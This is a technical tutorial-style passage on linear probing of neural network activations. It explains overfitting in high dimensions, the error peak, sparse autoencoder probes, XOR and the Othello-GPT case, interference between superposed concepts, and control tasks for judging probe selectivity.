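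When every training example is a support vector, the choice of loss hardly matters. Hinge loss and squared error give the same direction, and an unpenalised logistic probe approaches it too, because on separable data its direction converges to that of the SVM. If a researcher fits all three and they agree, that doesn't independently confirm the direction. The support vectors also can't be interpreted as the borderline cases of the concept, because they include every example.

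### Data piling

If a probe scores every positive training example exactly +1 and every negative one exactly −1, it has projected the whole training set onto two points. Marron, Todd and Ahn called this data piling in 2007.

Suppose 100 examples have 4,096 independent noise features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and labels of +1 or −1 assigned at random. A least-squares probe fits these labels exactly, so every training score is +1 or −1. Its weight vector has a length of about √(100/3,995), or 0.16, so the scores of new examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16, whatever their labels. The gap between the two classes' training scores is more than 12 times the standard deviation of the new scores, even though the classes don't differ.

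A plot of training activations projected onto the probe's direction would show two tight, widely separated clusters here. The plot is only informative if it shows held-out examples. To give each training example exactly the same score as the rest of its class, the weight vector w has to cancel whatever is peculiar to that example, and these cancellations are useless on new data.

### Low held-out accuracy with a strong signal

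Now suppose the activations do encode the property. Sixteen of the 4,096 features have a mean of +0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, and the other 4,080 carry no information about the property. Within each class, all features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are then +μ and −μ, where μ has length √(16 × 0.25) = 2. The best possible linear probe reaches an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

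A mean-difference probe has to estimate μ from n examples, and its estimate for each feature is off by about 1/√n. These errors are individually small, but their squares add up to d/n over all the features. The held-out accuracy is approximately

Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) )

With 100 training examples, the probe reaches 97.5% accuracy if it has only the 16 informative features. Adding 84 uninformative ones lowers this to 96.3%. With 1,000 features the accuracy is 86%, and with all 4,096 it is 72%. The weight on each uninformative feature is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for each informative one, but there are 4,080 uninformative features. Fan and Fan analysed this effect in 2008 and called it noise accumulation. If d/n becomes much larger than ‖μ‖⁴, accuracy falls to chance.

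Having more features than examples harms the probe's direction more than its accuracy. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and μ is ‖μ‖/√(‖μ‖² + d/n), or 0.30 here. Two probes trained on separate sets of 100 examples would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, although both are 72% accurate. Gao and colleagues derive the same kind of relation for penalised logistic probes, in which accuracy depends on the ratio between w's component along the true direction and its perpendicular component.

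A method that corrects for correlations between features must estimate those correlations, which adds another source of error. Bickel and Levina showed in 2004 that Fisher's linear discriminant, which makes this correction, can be no better than guessing when features far outnumber examples. They also showed that a simpler rule that ignores the correlations can do much better.

### The error peak

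In this setting, more examples always help the mean-difference probe, but they don't always help an unpenalised least-squares fit. The formula above gives the accuracy of the least-squares fit if we multiply the number inside Φ by √(1 − n/d) when there are fewer examples than features, and by √(1 − d/n) when there are more. With the same 4,096 features and μ, this gives the following accuracies.

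| Training examples | Mean-difference probe | Least squares without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 72% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 61% |
| 4,200 | 96% | 61% |
| 8,192 | 97% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 96% |

Doubling the training set from 2,000 to 4,000 examples lowers the least-squares probe's test accuracy by 27 percentage points, even though its training accuracy is 100% at both sizes. With 2,000 examples, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the shortest is fairly short, with a length of 0.57. With 4,000 examples, fitting every label exactly leaves very little choice of weights. The probe has to use directions in which the training activations barely vary, which requires large weights, and the length of the weight vector rises to 2.9. Once there are many more examples than features, an exact fit is impossible and the errors average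 out.

Hastie and colleagues analysed this peak for regression in 2019. When n is larger than d, the error from label noise is σ²d/(n − d), where σ² is the noise variance, so this error grows without limit as n falls towards d.

For an unpenalised logistic probe, the critical size is the number of training examples at which the classes stop being linearly separable, because with fewer examples no finite solution exists. This number is two examples per weight when the labels are random, and higher when the activations predict the labels.

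A penalty on the weights prevents the peak. The mean-difference probe in the table represents the extreme case of a very strong penalty. It does so well here only because the features are independent and have equal variance. In Gao and colleagues' tests on language models, mean-difference probes scored 7.15 percentage points below probes with a tuned penalty, averaged over layers, and about 3.6 points below probes with a weak fixed penalty.

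Their results on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech, may show what happens without tuning. The table gives held-out accuracy averaged over layers for three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Features per layer | Fixed penalty (C = 1) | Tuned penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 66.3% | 74.0% |

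The fixed-penalty probes suggest that larger models represent hate speech slightly less well, but tuning the penalty reverses the order. Extra features that the weak fixed penalty couldn't control would explain this, though the models differ in more than width. The pattern also has exceptions. With the fixed penalty, accuracy rose from 67.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 71.0% for the wider Llama-3.1-70B.

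Gao and colleagues also claim that accuracy depends more on the ratio of examples to features than on the number of examples. For each of 12 combinations of model, data set and layer, they trained probes on six different fractions of the data and compared the accuracies with a predictor based on their theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86. This is weaker support than it seems, because the number of features was constant within each combination, so the ratio and the number of examples rose and fell together. The reported correlations are also the best ones over a range of penalty strengths. Separating the effects of the ratio and the number of examples would require varying the number of features as well, for instance by giving the probe random subsets of them.

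### Do fewer features help?

In the example with 16 informative features, 100 examples are enough to find most of them. The estimated class difference of an informative feature is about five standard errors from zero, and very few of the 4,080 other features are more than four standard errors from zero by chance. A probe that keeps only the 16 features with the largest differences would be about 97% accurate, compared with 72% for a probe that uses all 4,096.

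This works because the signal is concentrated. If it were spread over 1,600 features instead, each with a mean of ±0.05, the length of μ would still be 2, and a mean-difference probe on all the features would still be 72% accurate with 100 examples. But no probe on 16 features could be more than Φ(0.2), or 58%, accurate.

The researcher must select features using only the training examples, because test examples used for selection are no longer held out. For example, if 200 examples have random labels and noise features, and a researcher uses all 200 to pick the best 16 of 4,096 features, then trains a probe on one half and tests it on the other, the test accuracy is nearly 80%.

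Sparse probing uses a restriction of this kind to study how a network distributes information over its units. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the approach to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes on at most k neurons, with varying k, for more than 100 properties of text and seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If k = 1 suffices, a single neuron tracks the property, as the sentiment neuron tracked the tone of reviews. They aimed to locate the information, which is a separate question from whether the restriction also makes a better detector.

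Individual neurons may also be the wrong features to choose from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The coefficients, called latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts. If a concept is spread over many neurons but concentrated in a few latents, a probe on those latents should need fewer examples.

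Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 binary classification data sets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They took the activation at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 features per layer, and used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose mean differed most between the two classes in the training set, and trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on them.

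The competing methods used the ordinary activations. They were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components (the directions of greatest variance), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

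They imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation AUC, and asked whether the chosen method does better on the test set when SAE probes are among the options. Picking the best SAE probe and the best baseline by their test scores would have favoured whichever side had more entries.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC went down slightly. The researchers had expected little from this case, since the benefit of a better set of features should appear when the data are poor. They therefore made the data worse in three ways:

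- Scarce data: 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024.
- Class imbalance: 19 proportions of positive examples from 5% to 95%, the same in training and test data.
- Label noise: 11 settings in which they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random, with the test labels left correct.

In the label-noise tests, the validation labels were corrupted too, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe that used 128 latents. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting in any of the three conditions, even though the practitioner chose them on up to 40 data sets. SAE probes also generalised worse than logistic regression in a separate test whose examples differed systematically from the training examples. The main results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

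Probes with more latents performed better than probes with fewer, so selecting only a few latents lost information. The L2 penalty on the ordinary probe already limits the damage from uninformative features without having to identify them, which is probably why such a simple method was hard to beat. The slight loss under standard conditions may come from choosing among methods, since each added method is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck.

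These results concern prediction. A probe on 16 labelled latents can still be easier to inspect than one on 3,584 features, but Kantamneni and colleagues give no reason to expect the smaller probe to be more accurate.

Accuracy can mislead when classes are imbalanced or labels are noisy. If 5% of the examples are positive, a probe that always predicts "negative" is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every example the same score. Label noise can leave training accuracy unchanged. With 1,024 examples in general position and 3,584 features, an unpenalised probe can fit the training labels perfectly even when half of them are flipped.

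### What to report

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of training examples and the number of features. For an unpenalised probe, readers can use these numbers to tell whether perfect training accuracy was guaranteed and whether the probe was near the error peak. To compare layers or models of different widths, readers need both numbers for each layer.

The number of examples can overstate how much data there is. A thousand sentences about 100 people contain less independent information than a thousand sentences about 1,000 people. Gao and colleagues tested their tuned logistic probe against a more elaborate nonlinear one on CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements, using two ways of splitting the data. When they split the statements at random, the logistic probe was 1.94 percentage points ahead. When they kept all statements about the same subject on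 the same side of the split, its lead was 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. When examples come in such groups, the number of groups belongs in the report too.

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples. The researcher trains the probe on random subsets of increasing size, several per size, and tests every probe on the same held-out data. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the final score partly reflects the amount of data. A dip where the numbers of examples and features are about equal suggests that the penalty is too weak. In the example with 4,096 features, the least-squares probe has 61% accuracy at 4,000 examples but 88% at 2,000. A researcher who had only the result at 4,000 would not know that the layer contains enough information for a much higher score.

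Held-out scores need confidence intervals because test sets are often small. If a probe classifies 90 of 100 test examples correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. With the same accuracy on 1,945 test examples, the average in Kantamneni and colleagues' data sets, the interval would run from about 89% to 91%. Some of their data sets had only 100 test examples, too few to detect a difference of two or three points on any one task. This is a good reason to average results over 113 data sets.

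This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. The choice of training examples also affects accuracy, and can have a larger effect when examples are scarce. Repeating the whole procedure on several random splits gives a rough estimate of this effect. Gao and colleagues did this five times. For Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, the accuracy at the best layer had a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the tuned logistic probe and 2.0 points for the mean-difference probe. Because the splits draw on the same examples, their results aren't independent, and the standard deviation can understate how much accuracy would change if the probe were trained on entirely new data.

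## What does a low score say about how the model represents a concept?

If a linear probe has converged, had plenty of training examples and a well-chosen penalty, and still scores low on held-out data, the activation may not contain the information, or may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. It's also possible that the labels don't match the distinction the network encodes, or that the layer holds so many concepts that they interfere with each other.

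### Information that is missing at one layer or token

In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at each token (a word or part of a word) can depend only on the text so far. In "The bank was steep", the activation at "bank" can't contain the information that the word means a river bank, because "steep" comes later. A probe trained at "bank" could only predict the meaning from how common each one is. A probe trained at the last token might do well on the same sentences.

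A probe's score also depends on the layer. Before the first attention step, which copies information between tokens, an activation depends only on its own token and that token's position. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies a network whose tokens are the moves of a board game. A linear probe for whether a square is empty had 76.8% accuracy just before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. We can't tell from the lower score whether the network as a whole keeps track of empty squares.

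### Why no line computes XOR

Take two properties p and q, each either 0 or 1. Their XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the activation is simply the pair (p, q), it determines the XOR completely. A linear probe with the score w₁p + w₂q + b would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for (0, 0): b < 0
- for (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b < 0
- for (1, 0): w₁ + b > 0
- for (0, 1): w₂ + b > 0

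Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no such probe exists. The points are the corners of a square with opposite corners labelled alike, the one arrangement of four points in Cover's count that no straight line could separate by label.

A line can still get three of the four corners right, for example by computing "p or q", so 75% accuracy is possible when all four combinations are equally common. But training may not produce such a line, because on perfectly balanced data the logistic loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. A fully converged probe may therefore do no better than chance even though the information is entirely present.

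One non-linear step makes the XOR linearly readable. A unit that computes r = max(0, p + q − 1) outputs 1 only if both properties are 1, and the XOR is then the weighted sum p + q − 2r. Linear steps can't do this, and Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear map, with or without an added constant, leaves linear separability unchanged if it keeps distinct activations distinct. The non-linear steps between layers can create or destroy separability, so a concept that is unreadable at one layer may be readable at the next, or the reverse.

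### The Othello network

The best-known misleading low score comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. The training data contained only lists of moves, and the model learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

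To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have made little difference. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a sceptic could then argue that such a tangled internal state isn't a representation of the board at all.

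Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but changed the labels their linear probes had to predict from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. The lowest error rates at any layer were as follows.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
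| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The old labels failed because a disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A layer can make both whose disc it is and whose turn it is linearly readable without making the colour linearly readable.

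The size of the error fits this explanation. Over a full game, a square is empty about 47% of the time, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the pieces on the others at random would be right about 74% of the time. The linear black-and-white probe was right 75.0% of the time. It had probably learned which squares were occupied and almost nothing about the colour of the pieces on them.

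The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the network's task, though they look odd to someone watching the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, so the same computation works for both sides. With these labels, linear probes succeeded even on an Othello network with a single layer.

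Evidence also suggests that the network uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, to change the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, based on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activation until a non-linear probe's output matches the altered board, averaged 0.12. Some attention heads, which copy information between tokens, also attended only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's.

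Even with the right labels, the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network does not fully compute the board because it has these cues, or uses the cues because it fails to compute the board. Either way, the low score at those moves is compatible with a good representation of the board earlier in the game.

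The network is small, but larger models may learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### XORs that linear probes can read

It is not easy to predict when a linear probe will score low on an XOR, because networks sometimes make XORs linearly readable. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested this with about 3,000 true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and took the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. A linear probe could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect held-out accuracy, although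 the network has no obvious use for this XOR.

Marks then shuffled the network's weights, which destroys what it learned in training. Probes could still detect the name and the negation separately, but accuracy on their XOR no longer exceeded the 75% that "p or q" achieves. So the result must come from something in the trained weights rather than from the network's size.

The finding isn't universal. A commenter on Marks's post tried a similar test on another model with Amazon reviews, combining the name with the sentiment of the review. Probes were over 90% accurate on each property but at most 75% accurate on the XOR. The commenter called this a low-confidence result. The Othello network is a clearer exception, since a disc's colour is an XOR of two things the network tracks, and linear probes couldn't recover the colour.

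One proposed explanation is that XORs are useful because, if p, q and their XOR are all linearly readable, so is every other yes-or-no function of p and q. Early layers have no information about which of these functions later layers will use, so computing many of them in advance might help.

The other explanation is that XORs become readable as a side effect. Any function of two binary properties can be written as c₀ + c₁p + c₂q + c₃pq, and the XOR is p + q − 2pq. A probe can therefore reconstruct the XOR if it can read p and q and the activation also contains any trace of the product pq. Such traces are easy to produce. Suppose the network writes p in two places, and the second copy comes out 10% weaker whenever q is present, perhaps because the same attention heads carry both. The activation then has the entries

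h₁ = p, h₂ = q, h₃ = p − 0.1pq

and the weighted sum −19h₁ + h₂ + 20h₃ equals the XOR exactly. Nothing in this network computes an XOR for its own use.

The side-effect explanation seems better supported. It predicts that XORs account for little of the variance in the activations and that a probe needs large weights to read them. In Marks's data, negation showed up along the direction of greatest variance, the name along the third, and the XOR only from the sixth onwards. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found the predicted weights in a toy network that computes the logical "and" of pairs of inputs. A probe can read both a single input and the XOR of two inputs from four groups of neurons, but its weight vector over those groups is about 2.4 times as long for the XOR as for a single input.

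For this reason, whether a probe finds an XOR can depend on the penalty. A penalty that does no harm when probing for p may rule out weights of 19 and 20, and weights that large also amplify noise in the activations. A low score on an XOR may mean that the trace of pq is weak rather than absent, and a high score doesn't show that the XOR is more than a by-product of other computations.

### Linearly represented but not linearly accessible

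A linear probe can fail even when the encoding is perfectly linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A layer represents m concepts linearly if its activation is the sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the value of concept i for this input and aᵢ is a fixed vector, the concept's representation vector. Concept i is linearly accessible if there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ for every input under consideration. Substituting the sum for h gives

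bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other concepts j

The terms for the other concepts are interference. They vanish if bᵢ is at right angles to every other representation vector, but that is generally impossible when there are more concepts than neurons.

For example, let two neurons represent three concepts with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and let at most one concept be present at a time. The activation is one of those three points, or (0, 0) when no concept is present. A non-linear probe can detect the third concept by checking whether the activation is near (0.4, 0.4). A linear probe can't, because this point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. The probe's score for (0.4, 0.4) is always 0.2 times its score for (0, 0) plus 0.4 times its score for each of the other two points, so a probe that scores those three points below zero also scores (0.4,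 0.4) below zero. The third concept is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. A third neuron that responded only to this concept would make it accessible.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons a layer needs if at most k of its m concepts are present at once. With the best non-linear decoding, older results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that

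- a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and
- the layer needs at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k).

With either linear or non-linear decoding, the layer can hold far more concepts than it has neurons, because the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with m, the total number of concepts. Doubling k, the number of concepts present at once, roughly doubles the neurons needed for non-linear decoding and roughly quadruples those needed for linear decoding.

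The square comes from how interference adds up. To keep the total from k concepts below an error ε, it is enough for each to contribute less than ε/k. Garg and colleagues use random directions, whose dot products shrink like 1/√d as the number of neurons d grows, so shrinking them to ε/k requires a number of neurons proportional to k²/ε². For a million concepts, with ten present at once and an error below 0.5, their construction needs about 22,000 neurons. With twenty present, it needs about 88,000. The lower limit on the number of neurons also holds when concepts are either present or absent and the probe only has to classify them, and giving the probe a bias and an activation function doesn't help much.

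These figures guarantee accuracy for every possible combination of concepts, including the worst. A probe's accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, where positive and negative interference partly cancel. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and 100 concepts present at once, each represented by a random vector of length one, and the probe is the concept's own vector. The interference then has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If the concept adds 1 to the score when present, a threshold at 0.5 is more than three standard deviations from the mean score of either class, so errors are rare. If the concept is represented only a fifth as strongly, the threshold is at 0.1 and accuracy falls to about 74%. Ordinary interference could therefore plausibly explain a mediocre score on a weakly represented concept, but it doesn't explain well a score near chance on a prominent one.

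### What a non-linear probe adds

After a low linear score, researchers often train a non-linear probe on the same activations. If it does much better on held-out data, the activations probably contain the information. The main doubt is that a flexible probe may have learned to compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing their trained network with their random-weight network. Switching from linear to non-linear probes reduced the lowest error from 20.4% to 1.7% in the trained network, but only from 26.7% to 25.4% in the random-weight one, so the probes' accuracy depended on something the trained network had learned.

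But the comparison doesn't show why the linear probe failed. The gap between the probes would look the same for an XOR, for mismatched labels and for a concept obscured by interference. In the Othello network, the non-linear probe recovered the colour of each disc, but presumably by combining ownership with whose turn it was, a computation the network may never perform. Researchers concluded from the probe's success that the board representation was non-linear, although it was linear when discs were labelled by ownership instead of colour.

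Researchers also disagree about which type of probe to prefer, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out both positions. Supporters of linear probes say that a weaker probe is more likely to rely on what the activations encode explicitly, while a stronger one may pick up signals that the model doesn't use. The opposing argument is that a more complex probe gives a less constrained estimate of all the information about a property that the activations contain. The two sides are measuring different things. A stronger probe is better for testing whether the information is there at all, provided it comes with a control, while a linear probe gives a closer measure of what a single unit in the next layer could read.

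A low score from a non-linear probe is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't represent the concept. The probe's training isn't convex, so it can settle on a poor solution, and the probe usually needs more examples than a linear one.

Whether an encoding counts as linear can depend on how the researcher describes the concept. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The network encodes distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly. Squared distance is arguably the more natural quantity for it to store, since the force depends on it. Similarly, the Othello network encodes colour non-linearly and ownership linearly. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful because it matches the attention heads and lets a researcher change the network's moves by adding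 a single vector.

### Telling the explanations apart

The tests below start with the cheapest. They assume that the researcher has already ruled out poor convergence and too few examples.

1. Train the same probe at other layers and at later tokens. If it does well elsewhere, the information was missing or unreadable only at the original place, and there may be nothing more to explain.
2. Break the errors down by class and by any other variable that might matter, such as topic, position or speaker. In the Othello network, this would probably have shown good accuracy on empty squares and near-chance accuracy on colours.
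3. Train separate probes within each value of a suspect variable. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour should succeed, and it should succeed on white's turns too, with its direction reversed. A jump in accuracy after such a split means that the original label was an XOR or a similar combination. The researcher can then look for a label that works on all the data.
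4. Train a non-linear probe, and train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the trained network gives much better results, the information is present. If the non-linear probe also scores low, absence becomes more likely, but a more complicated encoding is still possible.
5. Compare pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. If the concept is linearly represented, subtracting one activation from the other gives the same vector for every pair, because the contributions of all other concepts cancel. A consistent difference combined with a low probe score points to interference. With an XOR, the difference reverses when the other variable changes, so the average over all pairs is close to zero.

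The last test requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, which are easier to find in a board game than in ordinary text. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes the word as well as the sentiment, so a consistent difference between the activations could come from either change.

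## How can one tell that a high score comes from the representation and not from the probe?

Suppose a linear probe predicts the part of speech of each word (noun, verb and so on) with 97% accuracy on held-out sentences. The network may have computed each word's part of speech, but the probe could also have learned it from the training labels. The activation at a word encodes which word it is, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe could have learned that "table" is a noun and "of" is a preposition. Its held-out accuracy would still be high because the held-out sentences consist mostly of the same words. In that case, the probe gets only the word's identity from the activation and learned from its labels which part of speech goes with each word.

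### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing a label for each word. They replace the real labels with random ones, but give every occurrence of a word the same label. For English part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, choosing tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data. If they draw "adverb" for "table", it is labeled an adverb in every sentence.

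No network can have learned these assignments in advance. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words that don't occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

A control task must give every occurrence of a word the same random label. If each occurrence got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out data, and selectivity would only measure how far accuracy on the real task is above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits this condition when it describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs.

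Hewitt and Liang took activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words. They compared a linear probe with two non-linear probes, one with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and the other with two. Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations with a matrix of weights. In the control version, each vocabulary word always attaches to the same one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

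| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

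For part-of-speech tagging, the non-linear probes score 0.1 points higher than the linear ones on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control task. Their extra flexibility therefore adds almost nothing but the ability to memorise.

Linear probes need the random-tag control too, because the linear probe learned the random tags well enough to tag 71.2% of held-out words correctly. This is not so surprising, since a linear classifier on ELMo's 1,024 features could split about 2,000 points into two arbitrary groups, by Cover's count, and a few thousand common words make up most of ordinary text.

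Probes don't need most of their capacity for the real task. When Hewitt and Liang made the linear probe compress each activation to ten numbers, control accuracy fell to 64.0%, while real accuracy fell only to 97.0%. Shrinking the non-linear probe's single hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% and real accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help with non-linear ones.

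### What selectivity can and can't show

Selectivity measures what a probe can memorise, which may differ from what it memorised on the real task, so a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from the representation. A probe with a control accuracy of 93% might still have used a part-of-speech signal in the activations, but its 97.3% accuracy on the real task would not be good evidence for that signal.

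Control accuracy also depends on the activations. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% at its second, because it is harder to tell from the second layer which word an activation belongs to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of control tasks for this reason. Its probing method, which replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt, reached 74.48% on random tags. It would therefore rank as the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper rejects the assumption that, because the labels are random, control accuracy must come from the probe alone. A probe that learned the task entirely by itself should be able to do so from any representation.

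When each example is a different sentence, there may be no repeated word to attach the random labels to, so the researcher has to find something else that the training and test examples share. For true and false statements about people, it could be the person, and the control task would give each person a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in, and earlier states succeed more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can only solve it by reading the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. All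 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have read more than position.

### Embeddings, untrained networks and shuffled labels

Control tasks change the labels but keep the same activations. Training the same probe on a simpler representation, with the original labels, is also useful.

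The simplest baseline is the input embedding, the vector that the network looks up for each word before it takes any context into account. If a later layer scores higher than this baseline, it has added something to what the probe can read from the word alone. For part-of-speech tagging with a non-linear probe, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found 91.3% accuracy on ELMo's embeddings and 97.8% on its first contextual layer. On coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the embeddings scored 89.9% and the first contextual layer 92.9%. Without the baseline, a reader would credit the contextual layer with much that the probe could already read from the embeddings.

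An untrained copy of the network is a stricter baseline. It has the same architecture but random weights, so it mixes context into each activation, but not in a learned way. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained recurrent networks with an untrained one on part-of-speech tagging and on supertagging, a harder task in which 1,327 tags describe how a word combines with its neighbours. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

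The gap between the trained and untrained networks widened when Zhang and Bowman trained the classifier on only 1% of those sentences. The best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below every trained one, and even below a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the classifier was identifying neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from an activation, and these did better with the untrained network's activations than with those of any trained network.

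An untrained copy therefore shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture, without any learning. If the trained network scores clearly higher, training made the difference. If the scores are equal, the trained network may still represent the property, because the probe can reach the same accuracy by different routes. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes show this for parts of speech:

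| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, but word identities are much harder to read from the second layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer must rely on something ELMo learned. They also suggest that the first layer may beat the second because word identities are easier to read from the first. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that selectivity doesn't confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

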